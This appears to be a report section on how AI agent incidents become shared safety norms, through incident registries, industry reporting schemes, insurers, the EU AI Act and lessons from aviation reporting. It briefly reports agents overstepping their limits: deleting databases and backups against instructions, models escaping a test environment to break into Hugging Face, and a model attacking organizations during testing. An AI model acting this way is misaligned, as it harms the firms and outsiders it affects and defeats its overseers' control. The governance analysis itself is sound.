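When one firm adds a control after an incident, agents elsewhere become safer only if other firms adopt that control too. A safety norm is a shared expectation about what controls an agent must have before and while it acts. For example, firms might expect that no agent can delete backups, or that a person releases every payment to a new supplier. Norms may end up in laws or contracts or remain ordinary good practice. An incident contributes most to a norm when people outside the firm learn which control was missing, and whether they learn this depends largely on how the firm responds.

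### What other firms learn from each response

Other firms can learn a lot from a rollback if the reason becomes public. After a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups, any manager could conclude that backups should be kept where an agent can't reach them. But firms seldom publish their reasons, and others can't tell what went wrong just from hearing that a rival has switched off an agent.

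A firm that abandons an agent may not know what went wrong. In a survey published in 1995, Ewusi-Mensah and Przasnyski asked companies how they had reviewed their abandoned software projects. Most kept no records and made no formal effort to understand what had gone wrong or to learn from it. A firm whose live agent has harmed a customer has more reason to investigate than one that drops an unfinished program. Its logs may also make investigating easier, but its managers may be just as keen to forget the episode.

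Firms also copy withdrawals without knowing the reasons for them. Greve (1995), in *Jumping Ship*, argued that abandoning a strategy is contagious because managers can't tell how well it or the alternatives will perform, so they look to other organizations for clues. Data on radio stations supported this. Greve expected managers to be influenced most by organizations they could easily observe, so abandonment would spread between markets through corporate links. A bank might demote its refund agent after hearing that a sister company had done so. Such copying spreads caution, but if the bank never learns which check was missing, it may later restore the agent with the same gap. Withdrawals of agents may also spread less readily than changes in radio strategy, because outsiders can hear a station change its programs but can rarely see a change in an agent's permissions.

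When a firm fixes a problem without disclosing it, only that firm learns from it. Firms learn even less from shadow use, because an employee who breaks a rule by using an agent has a reason to hide the agent's mistakes.

Accepting risk can weaken a safety norm, because the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described inside NASA could also spread between firms. A firm deploying its first agent will probably ask its peers what controls they use, and may mistake gaps in those controls for standard practice.

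In the central case, about 25 of every 100 firms with autonomous agents demote or decommission one after a governance failure by the end of 2027, while perhaps 70 knowingly run agents with some governance gap. If one rollback in ten becomes public along with its cause (a guess), other firms can learn from two or three cases. They also see dozens of firms with weak controls apparently coming to no harm. Rollbacks at this rate will do little for safety norms unless somebody collects and explains the cases.

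### Incident reports and public databases

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. That is very few, given that 65% of the 418 professionals in a Cloud Security Alliance survey, or about 270, reported an agent-related incident at their organization in a single year. Many of those incidents were probably minor, but most can't have reached the public record.

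Of the registry's 487 records, 285 come from security research. They describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported, and only five involved real harm. Another 92 records describe failures without any attacker, and 87 of these involved real harm. In one, a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database on the software platform Replit despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Yet Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test set for agents, involved an attacker. A firm that relied on such tests would prepare for attacks and neglect failures that happen without an attacker.

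To develop a norm, people need to know which control failed, and the public sources covered this so poorly that the researchers left it out of their statistics. They warn against using the registry to calculate failure rates. For example, 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% for systems that needed human approval. This gap is not strong evidence for requiring approval, because the approval group includes only two records of attacks or accidents in actual use. Almost all the rest came from research or reported weaknesses, where harm is rare.

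Near misses could supply many more lessons, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for recording them. Official definitions mostly require actual harm. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" means death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York has adopted the same definition. If an agent paid $50,000 to a fraudster, the payment would probably not count as an incident under any of these laws.

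The most ambitious reporting plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). An industry coalition of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed it in August, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would report unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses, even if the agent had seemed to be in a simulation. They would send a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their fixes within 90 days. They would also keep the agent's prompts, actions and permissions as evidence. SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend shared controls.

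The plan would fill the biggest gap in the public record, but it was still open for comment when Axios described it, and it covers only security incidents, not every kind of costly mistake. Government alternatives are also still proposals. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary federal reporting hub, and Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a suggestion to require reports of the most serious events and invite voluntary reports of near misses.

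### Insurers' conditions and standards

An insurer can turn lessons from incidents into a norm by refusing to cover firms that lack a particular control, much as a home insurer may insist on certain locks. The AI exclusions now appearing in ordinary policies give firms a reason for caution without specifying what to fix. Insurers that base premiums on an agent's controls come closer to setting a norm, but such cover is still scarce.

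One of those insurers, AIUC, certifies agents against a standard called AIUC-1. Its requirement B006 is to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". Joshi and colleagues point out that AIUC-1 sets objectives like this but leaves the method to the firm. One firm might have separate software block any payment above a limit, while another might only instruct the model not to exceed it. The instruction is much weaker, because a model may misinterpret it or comply only in part. Unless auditors distinguish between the two methods, both firms could claim to meet the same standard.

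The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but agent-specific standards are still being written. Something like a norm has emerged among security specialists. Joshi and colleagues describe frameworks from Microsoft, Cisco and the security company Wallarm that all aim to check an agent's actions as it attempts them. US and allied cybersecurity agencies also recommend checking each action rather than checking only when the agent starts. Joshi and colleagues are developing software of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea, but the agencies reached it independently. Agreement among specialists doesn't show how many firms follow the advice.

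### The law and its dates

The EU's AI Act would make several controls compulsory for firms that use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring, credit or critical infrastructure. Under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, these firms (called deployers) must assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as defined by the Act, they must suspend its use, which is in effect a rollback, and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately.

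These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July and postponed them to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed the duties because the technical standards firms needed to show compliance weren't ready. The December 2027 date is four weeks before the end of that year, too late to have much effect on Gartner's forecast.

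The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in service on the starting date, unless their design changes significantly afterward. This rewards firms that deploy early. It isn't clear whether replacing an agent's underlying model would count as a significant change. Many agents, such as one that only pays suppliers' invoices, probably aren't high-risk.

The Commission can already enforce the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, and its first major test concerns agents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organizations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found insufficient the documents the companies had volunteered, and sent both companies requests for information.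 *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission succeeds, the largest developers could become legally required to contain agents during tests, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Firms that only use agents would be little affected directly.

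Both companies had made their incidents public, so an investigation could also discourage disclosure. This worry is weaker for OpenAI, because its victim already knew. According to a reader's comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI disclosed it. A firm can keep quiet much more easily when its agent harms only people who never notice.

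### The case for market discipline

Some people expect adequate norms to develop without new laws. They argue that when a firm with weak controls loses money and customers, its rivals notice and copy the firms that avoided trouble. They add that firms know their own agents better than a regulator does, so their controls should fit better. The argument has four premises: people see the failures, they attribute them correctly, the failures hurt those who caused them, and firms respond with better controls.

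People notice many failures that software misses. In a study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. A customer will notice a missing refund but may never notice that an agent leaked a file. One visible failure can also lead to the discovery of others. The CircleID commenter contends that Anthropic began searching its logs only after OpenAI's disclosure. The premise therefore holds fairly well for failures that reach customers, but poorly for those inside a firm or its suppliers.

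Attributing failures correctly is harder, because most documented agent failures involve several parts of a system and responsibility within a firm is often divided. Johnson and colleagues describe a program in Arkansas that cut home care hours for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people with low incomes, and report that nobody in the state could explain why the hours had fallen. They also found that owners of harmful algorithms often ignored or discredited their critics. If customers can't tell whether an agent failed because of bad governance or bad luck, good controls do little for a firm's reputation.

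Organizations often bear only part of the loss their failures cause. Customers can punish a careless shop by leaving it, but the people in Arkansas had no rival program to turn to, and the state took three years to drop this one. Job applicants whom an agent wrongly rejects can't take their business elsewhere either, because they were never the firm's customers.

Firms often respond with better controls when a failure gets enough attention, as Anthropic did after the summer's breaches. But a firm can also blame its supplier, or switch the agent off without learning anything from the failure.

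The weaknesses in market discipline multiply. Suppose a failure does $10 million of damage, all to outsiders. The victims notice it half the time, trace it to the right firm in 60% of those cases, and recover half their loss. On average, the firm pays $1.5 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $3 million on a control that is certain to prevent the failure. Market discipline will probably produce good norms against failures in which a firm quickly loses its own money or data, such as deleted databases. It is much less likely to produce them for leaks of other people's data or for unfair decisions.

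### Competition, and what a few large companies can do about it

Competition can keep controls weak even where firms bear all their own losses. Suppose a control would save each of two rivals $2 million a year, after paying for it. But the control slows service, and a firm that adopts it alone loses $4 million a year in profit to its faster rival, leaving it $2 million worse off. If both have the control, either can gain $2 million a year by dropping it while the other keeps it. So neither uses it, although each would be $2 million a year better off if both did.

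A few powerful companies can impose a norm on everyone at once. In 2004 the major payment card companies agreed on a common security standard for businesses that handle card data. They enforce it through contracts, so no legislature had to act. Fraud at careless shops was hurting the card system, and few shops could do without card payments. Suppliers of AI models have a similar interest, because a customer's incident can damage their reputation too. They could require that an agent have tested limits before it is allowed to act alone.

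This reply holds only where firms can't easily go elsewhere. A firm that dislikes one model supplier's conditions can switch to another or run an open model itself. Suppliers also earn more when customers delegate more to agents. Banks and card companies can more easily set conditions for agents that make payments, since every payment must pass through them. Firms will probably need a legal duty or greater liability before they pay for adequate controls against harm to people outside any such contract.

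### What aviation has that agents lack

Commercial aviation shows how incidents can produce lasting norms. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has operated since April 1976. NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's bulletin, gives the system's four principles as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but asked NASA to run it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that the FAA expected its enforcement role to discourage people from reporting.

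In the CircleID article, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot, describes using the system after clipping restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction, so Accascina mistook an order to stay out for permission to enter. Promptly reporting the mistake gave Accascina limited immunity from punishment, and the system could use the report to warn others about ambiguous wording.

| Condition | Aviation | AI agents, late 2026 |
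|---|---|---|
| Protection for those who report | Limited immunity for inadvertent violations | SAFE offers no legal protection |
| A neutral recipient | NASA, which has no power to punish | SAFE is an industry project, with governments as observers |
| Reports of near misses | Voluntary reports to NASA; compulsory reports in Europe | No widely adopted system, though SAFE would cover some |
| Public lessons | Bulletins and a database open to everyone | Public records seldom explain which control failed |
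| Detection by outsiders | Air traffic controllers can see a plane stray | Often only the firm has the logs |

Compulsory reporting can coexist with a confidential channel. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, describes European rules that require airlines and licensed staff to report near misses as well as incidents, alongside a voluntary confidential channel. An AI scheme would need the same balance, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the European rules as evidence that a scheme can require people to report without punishing those who do. Aviation also separates airlines, regulators and accident investigators. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

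Even with all these institutions, AI agents would differ from aviation in two ways. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, so they have a personal reason to report hazards, while a manager whose agent leaks customers' data may lose nothing. Aircraft also change slowly, but firms may replace an agent's model within months. Lessons about a particular model's behavior will go out of date, although lessons about permissions, backups and approval limits should last much longer.

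Legal immunity for AI companies would be hard to justify politically, as the CircleID commenter argues. But aviation's immunity protects individual pilots, and a firm can offer its staff similar protection without a change in the law. It could promise not to discipline employees who promptly report an unapproved agent or an honest mistake in supervising an approved one. The firm would then hear about failures that now stay hidden because employees use agents without approval. Other firms would benefit only if somebody removed the names and published the lessons.
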